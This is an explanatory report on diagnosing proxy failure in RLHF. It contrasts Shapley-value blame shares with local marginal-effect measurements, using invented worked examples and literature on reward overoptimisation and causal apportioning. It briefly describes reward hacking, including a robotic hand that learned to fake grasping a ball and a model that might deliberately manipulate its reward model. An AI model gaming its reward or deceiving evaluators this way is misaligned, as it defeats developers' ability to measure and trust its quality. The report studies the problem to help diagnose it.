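# Local sensitivity analysis as an alternative to global blame shares for proxy failure

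## Proxy failure and two ways to diagnose it

Proxy failure is a loss of real quality caused by optimising a stand-in for it. In language-model training, the stand-in is usually a reward model, a second neural network that scores responses roughly as a human judge would. Developers train the language model to raise that score, and for a while the responses improve too. With further training, the score can keep rising while the responses get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

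An engineering team that finds proxy failure in its system can diagnose it in two ways. It can divide the blame by assigning a percentage of the loss to each of the optimiser, the reward model and the training data. Or it can run a local sensitivity analysis to estimate which small change to the current system would help most. Both methods need some knowledge of the training pipeline.

### From comparisons to a trained model

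The pipeline is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that developers have already trained to follow instructions by imitating human-written answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a practical reason for training the model further: people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

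So the developers collect comparisons. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. Thousands of these comparisons form a preference data set.

Next they fit the reward model, which assigns each response y a single number r(y). The standard link between those numbers and the annotators' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

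P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of three points gives it a 95% chance. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding five points to every response's score leaves these probabilities unchanged, and a raw reward of 2.3 has no meaning by itself. Fitting means searching for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons.

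In the last stage the developers optimise the language model against the reward model. The model under optimisation is the policy (π below), and its starting version is the reference policy (π₀). They look for the policy that maximises

average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and τ sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form: it multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/τ) and rescales. With τ at 0.5, a response that scores one point above another gains a factor of about 7 in relative odds. With τ at 0.25 the factor is about 55. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts too far may collect high scores from its errors.

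Some researchers write the same trade-off with a hard limit, maximising average reward while keeping the KL divergence below a budget K. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this version and studies how large K should be for a given number of comparisons.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The definition of the divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over responses y from π of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

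With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. For example, suppose a policy copies the starting policy but gives only responses from a favoured set. If that set made up one in a thousand of the original responses, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

Reinforcement learning is one way to optimise against a reward model. A much simpler one leaves the policy's weights alone. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This selection amounts to a new policy, and its divergence from the old one has a well-known formula:

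KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If u is the fraction of the starting policy's responses that have lower reward than a given response, then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single random draw. For the highest-reward response among n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), so the log-ratio in the definition of KL is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for that response is −1/n, which gives the formula. At n = 1,000 the divergence is about 5.9 nats. Each doubling of n adds roughly 0.7 nats, and it takes 60,000 samples to reach 10.

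The derivation assumes that the policy practically never produces the same response twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact for long free-form answers, where repeats are rare, but it can be badly wrong for a yes-or-no question.

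A nat of KL also represents different amounts of optimisation under different optimisers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. Within one method, KL is a good measure of search strength, or how hard the system is pushing on the reward model.

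### Proxy reward and gold reward

Developers optimise the proxy reward and treat the gold reward as the true aim. In principle the gold reward measures what people want, but asking people often enough to trace a whole curve costs too much, so experimenters usually use a large reward model instead. They train a smaller proxy model on comparisons labelled by the large model, then track both scores during optimisation. Gao and colleagues also set the starting policy's average reward to zero and the variance of the gold scores to one, to make the size of gains and losses easier to interpret.

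This arrangement makes proxy failure measurable, but human labels can also miss what people intend, and comparing a proxy with a gold model doesn't measure that gap. Gao and colleagues point this out, citing a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on feedback from the same viewers would presumably have given the hand a high score.

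Overoptimisation is the range in which further optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. The gold reward typically follows an inverted U, and this range is its falling side. The term is narrower than reward hacking. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reserves "overoptimisation" for a measurable decline under a stronger evaluator and uses "reward hacking" for any behaviour that earns proxy reward in a way the developers would not endorse. The distinction matters for diagnosis because we can only divide up or differentiate a loss that we can measure.

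Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimisation in methods of that family. For mathematics and code, developers often use automatic checkers as the reward. Liu and colleagues regard these as a complement to preference training, because a checker can confirm an answer but cannot measure tone or helpfulness.

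### The usual suspects and their levers

When a preference-trained model goes wrong, people suspect the optimiser, the reward model or the training data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) groups the known problems of RLHF in nearly the same way, into problems with human feedback, the reward model and the policy.

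The data can be misleading even when every annotator is honest. Casper and colleagues imagine one kind of response that evaluators always value at 1, and another that they value at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest because they overlook its merits. The second kind is worth 4 on average, yet it loses most head-to-head comparisons. A reward model can also go wrong when trained on good data. If longer answers were better throughout the training set, it may learn that longer is always better, which stops being true at some length beyond those in the training set. The optimiser adds to the failure by moving the policy into the regions where the reward model is wrong.

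A lever is a quantity that engineers can change. Each suspect has its own:

| Suspect | Levers | One unit might be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimiser | KL penalty or budget, n in best-of-n, training steps | one nat, or one doubling of n |
| Reward model | number of parameters, number of models averaged together | one doubling, or one more model |
| Training data | number of comparisons, label quality, share of comparisons on recent outputs | 1,000 comparisons |

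The operating point is the current setting of all the levers. Policy size is also a lever, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three rows because a larger policy starts from better answers and may also search differently.

The suspected causes also influence one another. Casper and colleagues treat the problems of training the policy and the reward model together as a separate category, because the reward model shapes the policy and the policy's outputs become the next round of training data. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) go further and explain reward hacking as a whole as an interaction among a lossy score, strong search against that score, and mutual adaptation between policy and evaluator. This report uses "interaction" more narrowly, to mean that one lever's effect depends on the setting of another. For example, a tight KL budget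 can make an error in the reward model harmless if the policy never gets far enough to reach it.

### Two questions about the same failure

Software engineers face a version of this problem when they try to make programs faster. Their standard tool, the profiler, reports the share of running time each part of a program takes. *Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015) gives the example of code that draws a loading animation during a download. The code runs as long as the download does, so it takes a large share of the time, but speeding it up doesn't make the program faster.

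In their second example, a program runs two functions side by side, one taking about 6.7 seconds and the other about 6.4, and finishes when both are done. A conventional profiler attributed 55% of the time to the slower function and 45% to the faster one. Deleting the slower function would speed the program up by only 4.5%, because the other still takes about 6.4 seconds, and deleting the faster one would save no time. The profiler's percentages are accurate, but a programmer who reads them as a forecast of savings will overestimate those savings.

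Curtsinger and Berger built a tool that estimates the savings directly. It simulates speeding up a line of code by pausing everything else whenever that line runs, which has the same relative effect. For some lines the estimated benefit was negative, meaning that speeding them up would slow the program because they would interfere with other work more often. An ordinary profile cannot show this because it reports each line's share of running time, which cannot be negative.

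One of the two ways to diagnose proxy failure is to assign each cause a blame share, which is a fraction of the total failure, with the fractions summing to one. To calculate the shares, the analyst needs a "no fault" setting of the levers as a reference point and considers the whole change in gold reward between that setting and the present one. The analyst also needs a rule for splitting the change among causes that acted together. The best-known rule is the Shapley value.

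A marginal effect is the change in gold reward per small change in one lever at the operating point. If G is gold reward as a function of all the levers, the marginal effect of lever i is the partial derivative ∂G/∂xᵢ at that point. It describes what a small change from the operating point would do, so calculating it doesn't require a "no fault" setting for comparison. The marginal effects of different levers need not sum to any particular total.

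In an invented example, a team's chatbot has lost 0.30 units of gold reward since its best version. An analyst might assign 50% of the loss to the data, 30% to the reward model and 20% to the optimiser. By taking measurements at the operating point, the team might also find that lowering the KL budget by one nat recovers 0.08 units, while 10,000 more comparisons recover 0.02. Both findings can be right, so collecting more data may be a poor use of next week's budget even if the data account for half of the loss.

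### What local guidance has to deliver

Marginal effects look like the more direct tool for deciding what the team should do next. But they can replace blame shares only if they meet some conditions, none of which is met automatically.

Local sensitivities must be measurable. In an experiment with a gold model, a team can change one factor, retrain and measure the difference. In a deployed product, the gold reward mostly can't be observed. Testing a change to the reward model then generally means training a policy against it and having people judge the results, which Casper and colleagues describe as expensive and noisy. The effect of a small change can easily be smaller than the noise.

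The team must also pick the right next step. A nat and a thousand comparisons are different units, so the team has to divide the effect of each change by its cost before ranking the changes. Real steps are also rarely small. Teams don't commission comparisons one at a time, and a slope that holds for the first hundred may have flattened out by the hundred thousandth.

The guidance must also stay valid after the system changes, and in the two-function program it soon stops being valid. At first, each tenth of a second cut from the slower function takes a tenth off the total. After three tenths, the other function becomes the bottleneck, and further cuts to the first save no time. In preference training, each repair also changes the operating point, as does a larger policy or a harder search. Gao and colleagues urge caution in extrapolating their curves because a model that can deliberately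 manipulate the reward model might not follow trends that held for weaker models.

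## What a blame share measures when causes interact

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that we can assign amounts of a single outcome to its causes only when the causes act independently. He gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man makes the mortar while his partner does the bricklaying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks tells us nothing sensible about who contributed more.

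If the loss from proxy failure is a sum of separate terms for the optimiser, the reward model and the data, blame divides as it does for the first wall. Repairing a fault then removes the same amount of loss whatever the state of the other faults. Once the team has agreed on what the system would look like without its faults, each fault has only one possible share. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives an example from physics. It makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical one, and the two forces add.

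In proxy failure, strong search and reward-model errors usually do most of their harm in combination, so part of the loss appears only when both are present. If blame shares must sum to one, that part has to be divided between the two causes somehow.

### Three faults in six orders

Suppose a system has three faults: a KL budget that is too large (O, for optimiser), a reward model that is too small (R) and out-of-date preference data (D). Suppose also that the team could train the system with any combination of these faults and measure the loss of gold reward each time.

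| Faults present | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| O | 0 |
| R | 1 |
| D | 1 |
| O and R | 4 |
| O and D | 4 |
| R and D | 2 |
| O, R and D | 12 |

The large KL budget does no harm on its own, because a good reward model trained on good data can remain reliable under the extra search. The other two faults together cause a loss of only 2 units as long as the policy stays close to its starting point, but all three together cause a loss of 12.

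If we calculate shares by introducing the faults one at a time and assigning each the loss it adds, the shares depend on the order in which we introduce the faults.

| Order of introduction | Charge to O | Charge to R | Charge to D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O, R, D | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| O, D, R | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| R, O, D | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| R, D, O | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| D, O, R | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| D, R, O | 10 | 1 | 1 |
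| Average | 4.33 | 3.83 | 3.83 |

Two correct calculations can give the optimiser very different shares of the blame. The engineers responsible for the reward model might want to assign blame in the order of the training pipeline, with data first and the optimiser last, which gives the optimiser 83%. The engineers responsible for the optimiser could reply that their KL budget was harmless until the other faults appeared, so their share should be zero.

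The Shapley value is the average over all the orders, in the last row. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part. Here the shares come to about 36% for the optimiser and 32% each for the reward model and the data. As a formula, the amount assigned to fault i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S that leave out i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ L(S with i added) − L(S) ]

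where L(S) is the loss with the faults in S present, |S| is the number of faults in S, and n is the number of faults altogether. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the faults in S come before i.

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) describes the Shapley value as the only allocation that satisfies Shapley's four axioms. The amounts assigned to the faults must sum to the total loss. A fault that never changes the loss must get nothing. Two faults that add the same loss to every combination of the other faults must get equal amounts. If the loss is a sum, such as the loss on coding prompts plus the loss on medical prompts, dividing each part separately and adding each fault's shares must give the same result as dividing the whole.

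Only one rule satisfies all four axioms because we can write any table of losses as a sum of simpler tables, in each of which a fixed loss appears only when every member of some group of faults is present. In the example, R and D each contribute 1 alone, the pair O and R contributes 3, the pair O and D contributes 3, and the group of all three contributes 4. In each simpler table, the members of the group are interchangeable and the other faults have no effect, so the first three axioms force an equal split among the members. The fourth lets us add up the shares from each table. The optimiser therefore gets half of 3, half of 3 again and a third of 4, which makes 4.33.

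So 10 of the 12 units belong to combinations of faults, and the rule divides them equally. Equal division is a reasonable convention when nobody has grounds for a different one, but no measurement of the system could show that the optimiser caused 4.33 units of the loss.

With all three faults present, repairing the optimiser alone saves 10 units, and repairing either the reward model or the data alone saves 8. These savings sum to 26 units, more than twice the total loss, because the 4 units that need all three faults are counted three times, and the units that need a particular pair of faults are counted twice.

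If the repairs cost about the same, the team should start with the KL budget. After that, repairing the reward model or the data removes only 1 more unit of loss. If the team starts with the reward model, 4 units of loss remain and the ranking changes, because repairing the data would then remove all 4 and repairing the KL budget would remove 3. The gain from each repair depends on which ones came before, and a team that used the shares of 36, 32 and 32% as a spending plan would ignore this and divide the repair budget almost evenly.

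### What counts as normal

The first row of the loss table depends on a definition of "none". Defining it is harder than it looks because every system trained on human preferences has some KL budget and some label errors. A KL budget of zero would mean no optimisation at all.

In another invented case, the loss is the KL budget in nats multiplied by the percentage of mislabelled comparisons. The system has a budget of 10 nats and 6% of its comparisons are mislabelled, so the loss is 60. Here are the Shapley shares for different reference points.

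| "Normal" KL budget | "Normal" label errors | Loss to divide | Optimiser's share | Data's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 nats | 0% | 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 nats | 0% | 60 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 nats | 4% | 40 | 62.5% | 37.5% |

In the second row, for example, raising the KL budget first causes no loss because all the labels are still right. Raising it last causes a loss of 30. The average is 15 out of 60, or 25%. In the third row, the analyst has accepted that even careful annotators get 4% of comparisons wrong, and most of the blame moves to the optimiser. The system and its marginal effects at the operating point are the same in all three rows. Another nat increases the loss by 6 units, and another percentage point of label errors increases it by 10.

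The philosopher Robert Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, builds the reference point into his definition of a cause's strength:

strength = E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

Here E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the cause at its actual level, C₀ is the cause at some baseline level and W is the background, which stays fixed. He illustrates it with a farmer who can spend money on better fertiliser or on a better breed of plant. The better purchase depends on which upgrades are on offer. Upgrading to a mix with half expensive fertiliser adds 7.5 units to average plant height, while moving to two-thirds genetically modified plants adds 2.5. But if the choice is between a smaller fertiliser upgrade and a complete switch of breed, the fertiliser adds 3 units and the breed adds 5.

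Fertiliser and breed don't interact in Northcott's figures, so the order in which they are introduced doesn't affect their shares, but the reference point still does. In the three-fault example, with "repaired" as the baseline, his definition gives the savings of 10, 8 and 8 rather than the Shapley amounts.

### Lewontin on shares of variation

Lewontin's main target was analysis of variance, a statistical method that seems to avoid these problems. Nobody can say how many inches of a man's height he owes to his genes, so geneticists instead estimate how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with variation in genes. That proportion is the trait's heritability. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen put the heritability of IQ at about 80%, and some people concluded that spending more on schools would do little good, which Lewontin regarded as a fallacy. A trait can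 have a heritability of 1.0 and still change completely after a simple change of environment, which is why some inherited disorders of metabolism are treatable.

He explained that a variance share is "a local analysis" that holds only for the mix of genotypes and environments in the population sampled. The invented law from the previous example, loss equals KL budget times label errors, shows how much this matters.

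One lab trains four systems, combining KL budgets of 4 and 6 nats with label error rates of 1% and 9%. The losses are 4, 6, 36 and 54, with a variance of 441. Label errors account for 400 of this (91%), the KL budget for 25, and their interaction for the remaining 16. A second lab combines budgets of 1 and 9 nats with error rates of 4% and 6%, and finds that the KL budget accounts for 91%. The labs have the same law and the same average settings, and differ only in how widely they varied each factor. As Lewontin pointed out, a factor's share may be small because it has little effect or because it varied little.

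A source's share of the variance also doesn't predict what happens when someone removes that source of variation. In the first lab the KL budget accounts for only 6% of the variance, yet fixing it at 6 nats raises the variance from 441 to 576, because label errors do more damage at 6 nats than at 4. Lewontin described the same effect in genetics, where total variation can go up if everyone moves to an environment in which the genotypes differ more than usual.

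Lewontin wanted geneticists to measure the "norm of reaction" instead, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The eight-row table of losses above is a norm of reaction for three faults. With a full table we can calculate the effect of any repair or any kind of share, but full tables are rare. He reproduced one for the survival of fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures. Many of the survival curves crossed, so the best chromosome at one temperature was not the best at another.

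One of Lewontin's arguments also applies to marginal effects. Some scientists defended additive models as a first approximation, like the first terms of a Taylor series. Lewontin replied that such an approximation is justified only by an interest in what happens near the point of expansion. This is a serious objection to using an additive model for large changes. But an engineer choosing the next small adjustment is interested in what happens near the current point, so marginal effects are still useful for small changes.

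### Defences of apportioning

The philosopher Neven Sesardic has defended variance shares against Lewontin. He accepts that the shares are often local but says a local causal claim is still a causal claim. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, agrees that the claim that one difference produces another in a specific context is causal, though minimal. Sesardic also thinks that results carry over to populations that resemble the original. Oftedal doubts this, because environments that look similar can differ in ways that have large effects. The same doubt applies to training, where a team may not know in advance whether a new base model is a small change or a large one.

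Lu and Bourrat, in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, give heritability a more definite meaning, as the change in a population's variance that would result from eliminating its genetic differences. But when genes and environment interact, analysis of variance misestimates that change. The rise from 441 to 576 is an example of how large the error can be.

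Northcott criticises analysis of variance, but he thinks Lewontin's side goes too far in denying that we can apportion a single outcome. He says people find it senseless to divide one plant's height between genes and environment because they imagine the plant with no genes, or with no environment. Its height would be zero in either case, so each factor seems to deserve all the credit. Comparisons with more ordinary alternatives give more useful answers. In his example, a modified plant with expensive fertiliser grows to 85 units. It would have reached 55 with average fertiliser, and a normal breed would have reached 80 with the expensive kind. So the better fertiliser made a difference of 30 units and the better breed made a difference of 5. I think this is right, but these differences need not sum to the plant's height, so they are not blame shares in the sense of fractions of a total.

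Local knowledge can be more useful than global knowledge. In *When local causes are more explanatorily useful*, Bourrat imagines two genotypes and two environments. One genotype produces high anxiety in the first environment and low anxiety in the second, and the other does the reverse. Averaged over both environments, genotype appears to have no effect. Someone who knows the local effects could still reduce anxiety by changing the environment of people whose genotype produces high anxiety in their current one. A KL budget might behave similarly, with a larger budget helping under an accurate reward model and hurting under a poor one. Its average effect over many systems could then be close to zero, which is little help to a team with only one system to fix.

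### Shapley effects and their critics

Analysis of variance leaves the interaction term without an owner. Shapley effects assign it by applying Shapley's rule to variance. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, treat the uncertain inputs of a model as the players. The worth of a set of inputs u is the fraction of the output's variance that those inputs explain:

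c(u) = Var( E[Y | X_u] ) / Var(Y)

When the inputs are independent, each interaction's variance is split equally among the inputs involved. In the first lab, the KL budget's share is its own variance of 25 plus half the interaction variance of 16, which makes 33 out of a total of 441, or 7.5%. The other 92.5% goes to label errors.

The older Sobol indices either omit interactions or count them once for every input involved. Goda (2020) explains in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* that the first kind can sum to less than the total variance and the second to more, while Shapley effects always sum to exactly the total. However, Shapley effects are just as local as the shares Lewontin criticised, so the second lab would still get the opposite answer from the first.

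They can also require a lot of computation. Goda's algorithm evaluates the model (d + 1) × N times for d inputs and N samples, so three levers and 1,000 samples require 4,000 evaluations. That is easy when the model is a formula but hardly feasible when each evaluation is a complete training run. Iooss and Prieur reduce the computation by fitting a fast approximation of the model to a limited number of runs.

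Monteiro and colleagues warn that when inputs are correlated, an input with no effect on the output can still receive a positive share. Suppose a lab gives each KL budget its own version number, and only the budget affects the loss. The two predict the loss equally well, so each gets a 50% share.

Machine-learning researchers also use Shapley values to explain individual predictions, with the input features as the players. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that these explanations generally fail to serve their purpose, because they have mathematical properties people would not expect of an explanation and the underlying game doesn't match the uses their advocates propose. The paper advises against them except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Its abstract adds that fixing the mathematical problems introduces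 further complexity, such as the need for causal reasoning.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a feature can be irrelevant to a prediction and have a non-zero Shapley value, or be relevant and have a value of zero. In an invented example of the first kind, a bank's model approves anyone who has a salary or a guarantor. The four possible combinations are equally common, so it approves three-quarters of applicants. One applicant has a salary but no guarantor. The salary is enough for approval, so the missing guarantor is irrelevant. But revealing the missing guarantor first lowers the chance of approval from 75% to 50%, while revealing it after the salary changes nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −1/8.

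*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces such results to averaging over some sets of features that should not count. Researchers have responded mainly by changing the measure. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes an alternative consistent with feature relevance, and Monteiro and colleagues point to newer sensitivity indices designed not to credit inputs that have no effect.

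The objection about sets is weaker against the three-fault example, because the team could train the system described in each row of the loss table, whereas the bank's applicant never exists in a state where only the guarantor is known. The objection that shares don't match their use is harder to answer. If the team wants to know which repair to make, a fair division of the total doesn't show that.

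### Where shares are the right tool

Sometimes people need a fair division of the total. Suppose three suppliers must pay for the 12-unit failure. Charging each supplier what its repair would save would collect 26 units. Under the Shapley value, the charges add up to 12, interchangeable suppliers pay the same amount, and a supplier whose work never made a difference pays nothing. The reference point is also less arbitrary here, because a contract can specify the KL budget and the label quality that each supplier owed.

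Marginal effects would be a poor basis for accountability even if they summed to the right amount. If either of two faults is enough to cause the whole loss, repairing just one does not reduce the loss. An investigator who looked only at single repairs would find nobody responsible, whereas the Shapley value divides the loss equally between the two faults.

Shares also suit reports on past failures. Readers of an incident report usually want an account of the whole loss, and by the time they read it the engineers may have moved the system to a different operating point. The report should give the reference point and the rule for dividing interactions, because readers can't interpret the percentages without them. Some reports don't need percentages. Lewontin distinguished dividing an outcome among interacting causes from finding out which of two mutually exclusive causes produced it, and he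 thought the second worth doing where possible. Finding out whether a drop in quality came from a software bug or from ordinary overoptimisation may be an example of the second.

Variance shares are also reasonable for choosing research areas. Sesardic's example is cancer research, where they can help identify factors that deserve further study. Oftedal finds this more defensible than using heritability to set education policy, because the researchers are looking for leads and don't need the share to predict the effect of an intervention. Monteiro and colleagues describe a similar use in industries such as aerospace, where engineers want to rank the sources of a possible failure before it happens.

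A lab that plans several years ahead has reason to look beyond its current operating point. Once the team in the three-fault example has tightened its KL budget, a better reward model reduces the loss by only 1 unit. If future products will need the larger budget, research on reward models is worth much more than that. The Shapley value averages over systems with and without the tight budget, so it still assigns the reward model nearly a third of the original loss.

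## How marginal effects are measured and where one-at-a-time tests fail

The basic way to measure a marginal effect is to change one lever slightly, retrain, and see how much the gold reward moves. Measuring it doesn't require a "no fault" reference point or a rule for dividing interactions.

### The procedure

The team first lists the factors it could change and picks a unit for each. For some factors, such as reward-model size, the natural unit is a doubling, because going from 1 to 2 billion parameters probably matters far more than going from 101 to 102 billion.

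The team also has to decide what "everything else fixed" means. If it adds comparisons but keeps the KL penalty τ the same, the reward model may give more widely spread scores. Because the best policy multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by e^(r/τ), doubling every score gap has the same effect as halving τ. The policy then moves further from its starting point, and the test mixes the effect of more data with the effect of a weaker penalty. Holding the KL divergence fixed, for example at 10 nats, avoids this.

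For each lever, the team then trains systems one step above and one step below the operating point, using several seeds. A seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The repeats have to cover every stage that the lever affects. If the team trains ten policies against a single reward model, it learns nothing about how much the result depends on that reward model. Finally, it scores all the policies with the same gold model on the same prompts and calculates

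slope = (average G at x + h − average G at x − h) / 2h

where x is the lever's current setting and h is the step.

As an example, suppose the gold reward of the chatbot from the first section follows an invented formula:

G = 0.12K − 0.5K²/n

Here K is the KL budget in nats and n is the number of comparisons in tens of thousands. The first term is the benefit of optimisation. The second is the harm from reward-model errors, which grows faster than the benefit as K rises and shrinks as n rises. The team has K = 10 and n = 50 (500,000 comparisons), so G is 0.20. Cutting the budget to 9 nats raises G by 0.07 to 0.27, while increasing it to 11 lowers G by 0.09 to 0.11. The team gets the exact slope at the operating point, −0.08, only by stepping in both directions. The slope for data is 0.02 per 10,000 comparisons.

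The next step is to divide each gain by its cost. If one retraining costs $5,000 and 10,000 comparisons cost $20,000 to collect, cutting the budget by a nat gains 0.014 per $1,000 and buying comparisons gains 0.0008. Costs don't always grow in proportion to the size of the change. Retraining costs the same whether the team cuts one nat or three, while a larger n in best-of-n adds to the cost of every response the product gives.

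Testing the effect of adding data is awkward, because the team would have to buy the comparisons to find out whether they are worth buying. It can instead delete a random part of the data it has, but this tends to exaggerate the value of new data. In the example, deleting 100,000 comparisons lowers the gold reward by 0.25, while adding 100,000 raises it by only 0.17.

### Slopes, elasticities and interactions

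The gradient is the list of all the slopes at the operating point, here −0.08 per nat and 0.02 per 10,000 comparisons. Economists often prefer elasticities, which give the percentage change in the outcome for a 1% change in the input:

elasticity = (x / G) × ∂G/∂x

The elasticities in the example are −4 for the KL budget and 5 for the data. They are a poor measure for gold reward, whose zero is only a convention, even though having no units makes them look comparable. Adding 1 to every gold score shrinks them to −0.67 and 0.83 without changing the chatbot. The change in gold reward for a 1% increase in the lever is safer to report, and it is −0.008 for the budget and 0.01 for the data. Even these figures don't show where to spend money, since 1% more data means paying for 5,000 comparisons, while a 1% smaller KL budget needs only a retraining.

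A cross-derivative, ∂²G/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, is the rate at which one lever's slope changes as another lever moves. In the example, the slope for the KL budget is −0.13 per nat with 400,000 comparisons and about −0.05 with 600,000. To estimate the cross-derivative, the team trains systems at the four combinations of "up" and "down" for the two levers and calculates

[G(up, up) − G(up, down) − G(down, up) + G(down, down)] / 4hk

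where h and k are the two steps. The answer is about 0.004 per nat per 10,000 comparisons. It is positive because more data makes an extra nat less harmful.

With these quantities, the team can predict the result of changing several levers together:

ΔG ≈ Σ gᵢΔxᵢ + ½ Σ HᵢᵢΔxᵢ² + Σ HᵢⱼΔxᵢΔxⱼ

The g's are slopes, the Hᵢᵢ are second derivatives with respect to single levers, the Hᵢⱼ are cross-derivatives, and the last sum counts each pair of levers once. Suppose the team cuts the KL budget by 2 nats and adds 100,000 comparisons. The slopes alone predict a gain of 0.36. Curvature subtracts 0.04 for each of the two levers and the interaction subtracts another 0.08, which leaves 0.20. The exact gain from the formula is 0.23. The two changes together gain less than the sum of their separate gains because they reduce the same harm.

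An interaction matters when HᵢⱼΔxⱼ is about as large as gᵢ, because moving one lever is then enough to cancel or reverse the effect of the other. Dividing 0.08 by 0.004 gives 20, so the expansion predicts that a larger KL budget would stop being harmful after another 200,000 comparisons. The exact figure is 333,000, because the interaction weakens as data accumulate. The expansion is therefore reasonable for predicting that the sign will change, but it gives only a rough estimate of when.

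### More data, with and without a new KL budget

The value of more data depends on whether the team changes the KL budget afterwards. Here is the gold reward in the example before and after the team doubles its data.

| KL budget | 500,000 comparisons | 1,000,000 comparisons | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fixed at 3 nats | 0.27 | 0.315 | 0.045 |
| fixed at 10 nats | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| retuned each time (6, then 12 nats) | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

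At a budget of 10 nats, the comparison data look most valuable because they repair damage the team could have avoided with a lower budget. At 3 nats, they look nearly worthless because the policy never moves far enough to benefit from a better reward model. A cautious team might therefore conclude from accurate measurements that it should stop collecting comparisons.

For small changes, there is a neat way out. If K* is the best budget for a given amount of data, the effect of data with retuning is

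dG/dn = ∂G/∂n + (∂G/∂K) × (dK*/dn)

At the best budget, ∂G/∂K is zero, so the second term disappears and the two effects are equal. This is the envelope theorem. At 6 nats, both effects are 0.0072 per 10,000 comparisons, roughly a third of the 0.02 the team measured at 10 nats. The team should therefore tune the KL budget before measuring the value of data.

Large changes still need retuning. If the team doubles its data but stays at 6 nats, it gains 0.18, half of what it would gain by also moving to 12 nats. Retuning takes little extra work in an experiment with a gold model. The policy's divergence usually grows during training, so the team can save checkpoints, score each one with the gold model, and use the divergence at which the gold reward peaks.

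### How large a step to take

Two runs with identical settings give different gold rewards. If s is the standard deviation between such runs and the team trains m of them on each side, then

standard error of the slope = s / (h√(2m))

Suppose s is 0.05 and m is 4. With steps of one nat, the standard error for the KL budget is 0.018, and the slope of −0.08 is easy to detect. With steps of 10,000 comparisons, the standard error for data is also 0.018, nearly as large as the slope of 0.02, so the team can't tell whether more data helps. Reducing that error to 0.005 by repetition alone would take 50 runs on each side.

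A larger step needs fewer runs for the same precision. With steps of 100,000 comparisons, the same eight runs give an estimated slope of 0.021 per 10,000, with a standard error of 0.0018. But with steps of 400,000 the estimate is 0.056, nearly three times too high, because the lower system has only 100,000 comparisons left and performs very badly. For a moderate step h, the error from curvature is roughly h²/6 times the third derivative, so doubling the step quadruples this error while halving the noise.

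The team usually doesn't know the third derivative, but it can measure the slope with two step sizes. If steps of 50,000 and 100,000 comparisons give the same slope to within the noise, the longer step is probably short enough. If no step is large enough for its effect to exceed the noise and also small enough for the slope to hold, the team can't measure a useful marginal effect for that lever with the number of runs it can do.

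### The corners of the cube

Specialists in simulation modelling have long objected to changing one factor at a time. Their computer models of things like the climate or the spread of a drug through the body have many uncertain inputs. They use sensitivity analysis to trace a prediction's uncertainty back to those inputs.

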